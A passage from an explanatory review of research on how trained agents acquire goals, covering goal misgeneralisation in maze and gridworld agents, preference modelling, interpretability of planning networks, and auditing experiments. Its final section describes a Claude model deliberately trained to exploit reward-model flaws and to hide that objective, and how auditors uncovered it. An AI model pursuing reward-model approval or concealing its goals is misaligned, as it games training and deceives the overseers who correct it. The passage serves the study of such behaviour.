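It's also possible that the agent pursued keys only to open chests, but didn't detect that there were more keys than chests, which had never happened in training. A maze with no chests would help to settle this. If the agent could tell that there were none and still collected keys, it would presumably be pursuing keys for their own sake.

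The top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent already holds, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. It couldn't have been trying to obtain keys it already had, so it was probably reacting out of habit to the picture of a key.

Shah's team describe a similar case with shields. An agent moves around a grid that starts with five apples, five monsters and five shields. It gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 for running into a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both. The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, shields were useless, but the agent kept collecting them at the expense of apples. Agents trained in longer episodes picked up shields at that point only about as often as an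 agent moving at random.

But the agent trained on short episodes did not always prefer shields to apples. It behaved like something between an agent that always prefers shields and one that wants them only while there are monsters. We would expect this if it wanted shields partly for protection and partly for themselves. We would also expect it if the agent wanted only protection but was bad at recognising when it was safe, since it had rarely been safe in training.

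In the other case, which nobody designed to go wrong, an agent in a three-dimensional world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. The order changes every episode. In training, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah's team then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and scored far worse than an agent acting at random, even though the trained agent's observations included its past rewards.

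Following the bot was originally a means of finding the right spheres, and the agent kept doing it after receiving evidence that it no longer worked. Under the table of predictions, this counts against an instrumental goal, but only if the agent understands the change. The bots in training never went the wrong way, so the agent had no chance to learn that a penalty can mean it has a bad guide. Calling this goal misgeneralisation doesn't settle whether the goal is instrumental, because Shah's team require only that behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the agent represent or want it.

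### Yellow gems and colour channels

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. In testing, it preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it seemed to pursue yellow objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this description was at best approximate.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed a flaw in the test. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. In many mazes the agent could see only the gem, so it had no choice to make. They therefore built a simpler version with small mazes and pure colours. Training an agent now took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than a thousand agents.

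They began with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, in this case, its training mazes. All of them learned to reach a yellow line. Most then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

This is probably because a screen makes yellow by combining red and green, and the network receives red, green and blue as separate grids of numbers, or channels. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red channel or the green one. In the red channel, a yellow gem stands out and a green line doesn't. In the green channel, both stand out, and the line has the shape familiar from training. So an agent might seem to pursue colour or shape depending on which channel it happened to learn from.

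Further tests mostly supported this. Against a black background, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. Some results don't fit, though. Agents trained on a red line, which shows up only in the red channel, should have had no such ambiguity, but they split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this.

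For many of these agents, "bright in the red channel" would therefore have predicted their choices better than our label, "yellow". This tendency is still general, since it covers objects the agents had never encountered, but a person watching the screen would probably not think of it.

### Choosing between 276 pairs of objects

A single choice between a gem and a line reveals little about an agent. Brown and Young gave each of their agents many more choices. They first trained 12 agents, each on one object in randomly generated mazes. The objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, producing 96 more agents. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Another 190 agents also had distractors (objects that gave no reward) in some of their mazes.

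For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

To summarise the results, they used Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each object gets a score *V* for each agent, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

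1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

An object 200 points ahead of another should win 76% of the time. If A is 200 points ahead of B, and B is 200 ahead of C, A should beat C 91% of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reaching neither object also counts as a competitor, with a score of 0, so the agent usually ignores an object with a negative score when it is the only one available.

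Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. This consistency is surprising, since nothing in training encouraged consistent preferences among objects that earned no reward. But it isn't yet evidence of general goals, because an agent with 24 unrelated desires of different strengths would pass the same test.

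To look for something more general, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature, such as being red or being a cross. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But while an agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

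The agents in the earlier experiments had seemed to respond more to colour than to shape, plausibly because the shapes of small objects were hard to recognise. In the largest of the original mazes, an object was only two or three pixels wide in the image the agent received, whereas Brown and Young drew each object 16 pixels wide.

Early training also had lasting effects on the scores, as Byrnes's "finders keepers" would predict. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds to most others, and had come to value crosses as well. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses mainly became keener on red, and cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. So when two training objects shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

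### A model of how the values form

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The model describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else. The object's value to the agent is

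V = φ · Sw

Here w is the list of ten numbers that training changes. S is a fixed matrix, the same for every agent, that determines how easily each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects others. Because the formula is linear, the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of a cross. If the red cross is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−V</sup>).

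Training on an object should raise P, but real agents are never perfect. The simulation therefore increases

J = P + τh(P)

where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P). This second term is largest when P is one half, so it holds P below 1, and τ determines how strongly. To find out how w changes, we need the slope of J with respect to w, which is a product of three parts:

1. The slope of J with respect to P is 1 + τ log((1 − P)/P). Since (1 − P)/P equals e<sup>−V</sup>, this simplifies to 1 − τV.
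2. The slope of P with respect to V is P(1 − P).
3. The slope of V with respect to w is S<sup>T</sup>φ, where S<sup>T</sup> is S with its rows and columns swapped.

Multiplying them gives

∇J = (1 − τV) P(1 − P) S<sup>T</sup>φ

Everything before S<sup>T</sup>φ is a single number, so training on one object always moves w along the same straight line. It stops when V reaches 1/τ. The points w at which the object has exactly this value form a hyperplane, the equivalent in ten dimensions of a flat sheet in three. Since S<sup>T</sup>φ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, w moves to the nearest point on it, which mathematicians call a projection:

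w<sub>new</sub> = w<sub>old</sub> + [(1/τ − V<sub>old</sub>) / ‖S<sup>T</sup>φ‖²] S<sup>T</sup>φ

A second stage of training projects the result onto the hyperplane for the second object. The formula assumes that each stage runs to completion, but Brown and Young's simulation takes 100 small steps. The formula also leaves out distractors, which add a push away from their own features.

A simplified case shows why early training has lasting effects. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, all values start at 0, and training stops when the object is worth 2.

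| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on blue diamonds, a red cross is worth nothing, so red and cross each gain 1, while blue and diamond keep their values. After training on red diamonds, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so red and cross split the remaining 1 equally. Cross therefore ends up with half the value it gains in the first case.

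In the real model, the features differ in strength. If we ignore the small starting values, the fitted matrix implies that shape supplies about 67% of a red cross's value to an agent trained on red crosses, but only about 44% of a red diamond's value to an agent trained on red diamonds. These shares agree with the preferences Brown and Young observed in the two agents.

The matrix has 55 adjustable entries, which with τ and the starting value make 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared this model with several others by measuring how far each model's predicted frequencies were from the observed ones, with 0 for a perfect match. They also fitted each model to the agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the frequencies for agents with two.

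| Model | Parameters | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Young's model | 57 | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 57 | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, but training on one feature can't affect others | 67 | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| Training on one feature can't affect others | 12 | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
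| Ignores every stage but the last | 57 | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

Ignoring the first training stage makes the predictions much worse, so the agents weren't pursuing only what they had trained on last. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference on the full data. Order affects individual agents, as with red diamonds and red crosses, but it explains little of the variation across all of them.

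### Whether an agent wants crosses

Brown and Young's feature values, like the factors that Reiss found in questionnaires, might only be a compact description of choices that have some other cause. So they don't establish that an agent goes for red crosses because it has two more general goals, one for crosses and one for red things.

Game and maze agents provide better evidence than questionnaires can. Someone who likes both raspberries and chocolate may have learned to like each separately. But an agent trained only on red crosses has had no chance to learn a separate desire for green ones, so if it goes for a green cross, something it learned about red crosses must have carried over. The model can also predict what preferences new training will produce, which a summary of past choices could not do.

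This description is incomplete. Brown and Young fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices to find the lowest error any model of this kind could reach, which was 0.1247. When they instead gave each agent a separate value for every object, the error fell to 0.0921. So the agents also had preferences for or against particular objects that can't be explained by adding a value for colour to a value for shape.

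The agent may also carry over a way of recognising things rather than a goal. A woman who waves at a stranger in her friend's coat has mistaken him for her friend; she doesn't want to meet people in coats. Perhaps an agent trained on red crosses likewise wants only red crosses, and its network responds to a green cross as a poor example of one. The woman will lose interest when she sees the stranger's face, but the maze agent can't discover its mistake, because the episode ends when it reaches the object and its network has no memory of earlier images. An agent making this mistake and an agent with a more general goal would therefore make the same choices in these tests.

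A version of devaluation might help test whether an agent's desire for red crosses depends on a general desire for crosses. Experimenters could penalise one agent for reaching green and blue crosses and a control agent for reaching green and blue rings, then offer both a red cross. If the desire does depend on the general one, the first agent should lose more interest. The training with distractors was a mild version of this, because in the model it lowers the value of the distractor's features. A model that Brown and Young had fitted without distractors predicted the agents trained with distractors about as well as it should have, with an error of 0.1535. But a penalty could also change how the network recognises crosses, so experimenters should also look inside the network, as other researchers have done with a cheese-seeking maze agent.

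The agent's lasting interest in blue diamonds is similarly ambiguous. Without distractors, the second stage of training contained no blue diamonds, so the agent had no chance to learn that they no longer earned reward. It might therefore have kept pursuing them even if it had wanted them only for the reward. Balleine's rats kept working for food when they were full for much the same reason. A fairer test would leave unrewarded blue diamonds in the maze during the second stage.

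Brown and Young's agents all used the same type of network, learning algorithm and kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The strong influence of shapes on their preferences may be specific to this type of network. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can reverse a preference. Among 512 agents whose training differed only in the seed, exactly one was fully competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The patterns across Brown and Young's dozens of agents are unlikely to be due to the choice of seed, but any single agent's preferences could be.

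### Training on the levels an agent gets wrong

If an agent learns the wrong goal because training rarely distinguishes it from the right one, an obvious remedy is to train the agent on situations where the two goals call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes a way to find these situations automatically, without knowing in advance what the wrong goal will be.

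Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and an agent can earn a reward of at most 1 per maze. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training might stop without correcting it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the gap between the average reward training reaches and the best possible average.

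Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best achievable score in a maze and the agent's actual score. A second program, the adversary, picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If an agent heads for the corner regardless of the cheese, the adversary will keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the agent may then lose nearly 1 per maze instead of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum will also score within that margin of the best possible agent on any mixture of the available mazes. The guarantee covers only mazes the adversary could have chosen, and it requires the reward to be correct in all of them. It also concerns only the agent's score, so an agent that pursues cheese and one that pursues reward could both satisfy it.

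In practice, the adversary has to search for high-regret mazes and estimate their regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two versions. Both store the mazes with the highest regret and reuse them, and the second also makes altered copies. They tested both on new versions of the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests games, and on a game in which the cheese usually lies on a dish and the agent may learn to look for the dish.

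With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% of their training mazes to be revealing to learn the right goal in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every version of the new method succeeded when 1% of the mazes were revealing. The version that makes altered copies of mazes did best when the researchers calculated the regret exactly. It then worked in all three games even when only one training maze in 100,000 was revealing. If the alterations could also move the cheese, it could succeed even when none of the starting mazes were revealing.

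For most real tasks nobody can calculate the best possible score, so the adversary has to estimate it, for example from the best score the agent has ever achieved in that maze. This worked badly in the keys and chests game, where the version with altered copies did worse than ordinary training. The revealing mazes have ten keys and only three chests, and an agent collecting keys rarely opens the chests quickly. Its best score therefore stays low, which keeps the estimated regret low, so the adversary passes over the mazes that would teach the agent when to stop collecting keys.

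## Finding learned goals inside a network

Choices alone may not show whether an agent wants crosses in general or mistakes a green cross for a red one. But researchers can also record and change what happens inside the network as it runs, which nobody could do with the students who watched Elaine.

Before looking inside, it helps to decide what would count as evidence that a narrow goal derives from a general one. Suppose an agent fetches red gems because it wants doors open. We would expect to find the following in its network:

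1. Activity that represents an open door as the thing to bring about appears before activity that marks the gem as the place to go.
2. Altering the activity about the door changes what the agent goes for. If the network now aims at a door that takes a blue key, the agent heads for the blue key.
3. Removing the activity about the door ends the pursuit of gems, although the agent can still see gems and find its way to them.

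Timing is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because a signal can precede an event without causing it, as a falling barometer precedes a storm. Removal is stronger evidence, but the agent must still be able to see and reach gems, since damage that left it unable to find its way would also stop it fetching them. This condition rules out an alternative explanation, as Adams and Dickinson's control group did. A Q-learning agent that only stores a value of 9 for gems would fail all these tests.

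An agent could also pass the test for the wrong reason. Its network has to represent doors to know where they are. If researchers erased that information, the agent would stop fetching gems even if its goals hadn't changed. To show that one goal derives from another, researchers have to change the agent's goals without changing what it perceives.

### Probes, edits and ablation

Each unit in a network outputs a number, its activation, which affects later units. Networks that process images or game boards usually arrange activations in channels. A channel is a grid whose positions correspond to places in the image or on the board, so it can work like a map.

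A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations. The most common kind gives each possible answer a score,

score = w · g

where g is the list of activations and w is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The probe predicts whichever answer scores highest.

A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, you can read the time from a clock in a photograph of a birthday party, even if the photographer wasn't trying to record it.

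To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch what the agent does. They can add w to g, which raises the score for that answer. For example, if w is (1, 2) and g is (3, 1), the score is 5, and adding w changes g to (4, 3) and the score to 10. They can also replace activations with ones from a run in a different situation (patching, or resampling), or ablate them, usually by setting them to zero.

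Ablation results can be hard to interpret. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe on a language model's activations to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. They then zeroed the 1% of units in one layer that the probe relied on most. The model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, whereas zeroing a random 1% raised it slightly to 77.0%. Factual recall changed much less, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

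Xu and colleagues call these units value neurons because their activity tracks expected success. But expecting success differs from wanting it. A student can expect to fail an exam and still want to pass. Xu and colleagues also warn that they may partly have picked out units with unusually large activations. In the next layer, zeroing the value neurons cut accuracy to 13.6%, but zeroing units chosen by a general-purpose pruning method also cut it, to 48.2%.

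### A maze agent with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside one of the cheese-seeking mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During this agent's training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

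In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict which route it would take with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which improved the prediction slightly even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would respond only to the number of steps, so this agent also seems to be attracted to cheese that looks close. Shard theory would predict something like this, though Turner, a proponent of the theory, supervised the study.

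A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels and 32,768 activations. By looking at pictures of the channels, Mini and colleagues found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they must carry some other information too.

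When the researchers set a single activation, at one position in one channel, to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. They measured control as the average probability, per step, that the agent would follow the direct path to a chosen square. In mid-sized mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without error less than 3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese gave better control than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

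The researchers also tried to remove the agent's interest in cheese. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the agent ran. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, probably because it stopped the agent from seeing cheese at that location, not because it removed the agent's desire for cheese. In many mazes the agent behaved as if the cheese had been hidden, and the difference recorded in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the difference didn't make the agent pursue the cheese more.

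A similar edit drew the agent more strongly to the corner, and the researchers could combine the two edits so that the agent ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. They conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. If the goals were independent, we would expect to be able to change one pursuit without the other. But this would also be possible if both were means to one end. For example, an edit could make an agent overlook a gem without affecting its interest in a key, even if it wanted both for opening doors.

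The study therefore shows that certain activity directs the agent's narrow pursuit of cheese, and that altering this activity redirects the pursuit. It doesn't identify a general goal whose alteration or removal would affect both the activity and the pursuit. The channels might also track anything yellow, as Rajcic and Søgaard would point out. Researchers could check this by swapping the cheese for other objects and watching the same 11 channels.

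### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. It can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Most good moves make sense only because of later ones. For example, the agent walks to the left of a box to push it right, and pushes it right to line it up with a gap that leads to a target. Each step in this plan is a subgoal worth reaching because it leads to the next, so a network that makes such plans and acts on them has narrow goals that derive from a wider one.

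Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that has no separate model of the game. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. To check that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves, the researchers trained other probes on the board image alone, and these did far worse.

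The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when the researchers drew them on the board. In some levels, the network started with a simple route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or switched a box to a different target. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans in levels they had built with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the path to take. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route, so a successful edit changed the agent's plan but not its goal. In the network's last layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded 98.8% of the time and edits to a box's path 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar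 size.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on harder levels. The table compares how well the researchers' probes predicted the future (scored from 0 to 100) with how often editing the same information changed the agent's action accordingly. In the best-case column, an edit counts as a success if it worked for any of the alternatives the researchers tried.

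| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but editing the information either probe found had little effect. The last row, for the next target, matters most because filling a target is closer to a final goal than pushing a box in some direction. The network contains some information about which target comes next, but changing it rarely changed the agent's action. Either the network makes little use of this information, or the probe detected a by-product of what the network does use.

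When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This is some evidence that the network derives its plans from a goal that the edit did not change.

The agent also does something that looks like a means of gaining time to plan. At the start of some levels, it walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan tends to be worse than usual when it starts circling, and improves faster than usual while it circles. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. This is the case in the table of predictions where the agent gets the general good, here time to plan, in another way and stops pursuing the means. The agent needn't have a goal of gaining time, though. Training may only have taught it to avoid pushing boxes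 while its plan is unfinished, so it circles instead.

### How a target produces a plan

In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network builds its plans. They could read plans directly from individual channels, without a probe. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. When the researchers erased what these channels remembered from one step to the next, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing the memory of a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share solved by 41.3%.

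The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Activity appears next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It spreads forwards from each box and backwards from each target, one or a few squares at a time, until the paths meet.
3. If a path runs into a wall, negative activity appears there and spreads back along the path. This weakens the earlier pushes and lets another route take over.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

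In one level, the researchers forced the activity at a wall to stay positive, and the network kept a plan that ran through the wall. This is an internal version of the case in which a means stops leading to its end. The network normally drops a push that no longer leads to a target, and the researchers used this edit to identify the signal that makes it do so.

This is good evidence that the goal of making a particular push derives from the goal of getting a box onto a target. The evidence doesn't fit the expected order neatly, because the network starts some pushes from the box before anything connects them to a target. Erasing the memory of the 37 other channels also doesn't test what happens when the target is removed, because although some of those channels mark the targets, the network's input shows the targets again at every step.

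The Sokoban agent may also have no separate activity that represents the general goal of getting boxes onto targets. A person's thirst comes and goes, so something in the brain has to vary with it. The agent has the same goal in every level, and its fixed weights make paths start at targets. To change that goal, researchers might have to edit the weights so that paths start somewhere else, such as at a patch of floor. Looking only for activity that appears before the narrow goal could miss a general goal built into the weights.

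The agent's goal of filling each target may derive from a goal of finishing the level. Training gave the agent 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for completing the level. In levels that it solved only with extra time to think, the agent placed its first box about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. With the extra time it waited, so it can delay filling one target in order to fill the others. But an agent with four separate goals, one for each box, would also wait if placing the first box stranded the other three.

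The network prefers short routes, but its choice of route doesn't seem to depend on any goal of saving steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity in the path channels doesn't reflect a route's length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The penalty of 0.1 points per step presumably shaped this process in training, but someone who saw only the penalty and the agent's behavior might infer too readily that the agent wants to save steps.

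The two papers differ on whether the network evaluates its plans. In 2024, the researchers could not find activity that represented a plan's value, and doubted that the network compared complete plans. In 2025, they argued that activity in the path channels works roughly like a value. They now regard the network as a mesa-optimizer, a 2019 term for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning, and it does seem to be one, at least within Sokoban. Its reasoning does derive pushes from targets, but over a much narrower range than the step from relieving hunger to wanting a salad.

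### A key with no door

Language models are harder to study in this way because they can do so many things. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a simple task in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, itself and a goal square, and chose one move at a time.

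In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded every time. In another version, there was no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

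Without the door, key collection fell from 100% to 17%, so the model seems to have collected the key mostly as a means of opening the door. The remaining 17% resembles the behaviour of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which collected keys they couldn't use. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But they also told the model that it must pick up the key before it could open a door, and described the rules for keys at some length. This could have led it to treat keys as important even when there was no door. It also meant that the model didn't have to work out for itself that the key was a means. Giving the same rules for an object called a "spoon" would help separate the two explanations, since few games reward collecting spoons.

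Using the ordinary task without keys, the researchers trained probes to predict what each square contained from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network probe was right for up to 75.7% of squares on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It located the agent and the goal only roughly, but its best guesses were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

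Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the first five moves together better from the earlier activations, but still got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to represent a rough plan before it reasons, and mainly the next move afterwards.

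Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its internal picture of the grid, as decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. This comparison helps separate a mistaken belief from a missing goal. Overall, however, the decoded grid did not predict the model's moves better than the real grid did. Averaged across grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were best on the decoded grid and about 87% on the real one.

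The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour from inside, with much less encouraging results. They copied in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying one layer at a time did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Copying the activations for the grid's symbols in all layers at once always changed it, but this is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so we can learn little from this result about how the model represents its goal.

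The study provides only some of the preliminary evidence described at the start. Information about the goal and the coming moves was present before the model reasoned, but this doesn't show which appeared first or whether one depended on the other. The door test shows a narrow goal lapsing when it is no longer needed, but the test changed the grid rather than the network. Researchers could learn more by combining the two parts of the study. They could probe for the key as a destination while a door blocks the way, then edit the model's activity that represents the door.

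### A common scale for different tasks

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) also found signs of subgoals, in a network trained on records of agents pursuing goals in a grid world. The records didn't label the subgoals, but a probe's accuracy in identifying them rose from 30% to about 50% about halfway through the network. This shows that the network contained information about subgoals, but doesn't by itself show that they depended on a wider goal.

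The experiment in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to altering something general and watching specific choices change. Researchers had the language model Gemma choose between pairs of tasks. They had found a direction in its activations, which they call the preference vector, and they added it to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. By varying which task they favoured and how strongly, they could move the probability that the model chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

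The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so it isn't specific to one kind of task. The edits had their greatest effect in an earlier layer than the one where a probe generalised best, so the best layer for reading information isn't necessarily the best one to edit.

This meets part of the standard, since altering one general feature of the network changes many specific choices. But the feature may be a scale for comparing goals rather than a goal itself. Someone who wants raspberries and chocolate for unrelated reasons still has to choose between them if they can afford only one. To choose, they have to compare the two desires, and anyone who could tamper with that comparison could control what they buy. That wouldn't show that they want both for the sake of something else.

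To distinguish a scale for ranking tasks from a goal, researchers would have to find out why the model ranks each task where it does. Suppose it ranks some tasks highly because it has the goal of pleasing its user. Removing that goal should lower all of those tasks, but the model should still be able to compare the rest. If the model values each task separately, lowering the value of one should not change the value of the others.

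## When narrow training gives a language model a general disposition

Researchers can train a model on something narrow and see what else changes, instead of editing its activity. The results are easiest to interpret when the researchers have planted a general goal themselves, because they know what to look for.

### A model built to please reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a version of Anthropic's model Claude the hidden objective of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training. They did so in three steps:

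1. They trained the model on synthetic documents that described 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give a recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate, even if it is a recipe for onion soup.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these flaws in its answers, but left five of them out.
3. They trained it to hide the objective when people asked about it.

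In a test on the five remaining flaws, the model exploited them too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. We would expect this if it wanted to please reward models, since it had read that these flaws raise the score, whereas a model that had learned a separate habit for each flaw it practised should have ignored them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and found that the result depended on the training method. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made the model exploit both the practised and the held-out flaws more. Training it only to imitate the better answers also made it exploit the practised flaws more, but it exploited the held-out flaws less than it had after training on the documents alone. They suggest that it learned not to exploit held-out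 flaws because some of the answers it imitated had passed up chances to do so.

The model might exploit the five held-out flaws because the documents described them along with the others, so this is not conclusive evidence of a general objective. A second test avoids this problem by using new preferences. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. They then asked the model about an unrelated article. During training, the original model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences over the others' grew by 11 percentage points, while the Llama copy's hardly grew.

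The original model therefore adopted new habits after learning that a reward model would score them highly, as we would expect if its narrow goals derived from a general one. The Llama copy may have learned only to do what the documents described.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the Llama copy with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activity into many features. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged people to vote, all of which exploit flaws described in the documents. It was also active on the documents themselves. This could be because a single objective drives all these habits, or because the model recognises them as items from the same list. Switching the feature off would at least show whether the habits depend on it.

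Four teams investigated the original model without knowing how it had been trained, and three discovered its objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. Marks and colleagues found that the model sometimes revealed the objective when they had it write the user's next message (1.2% of attempts) or describe the assistant in the third person (11.4%). Neither method worked on the finished Llama copy.

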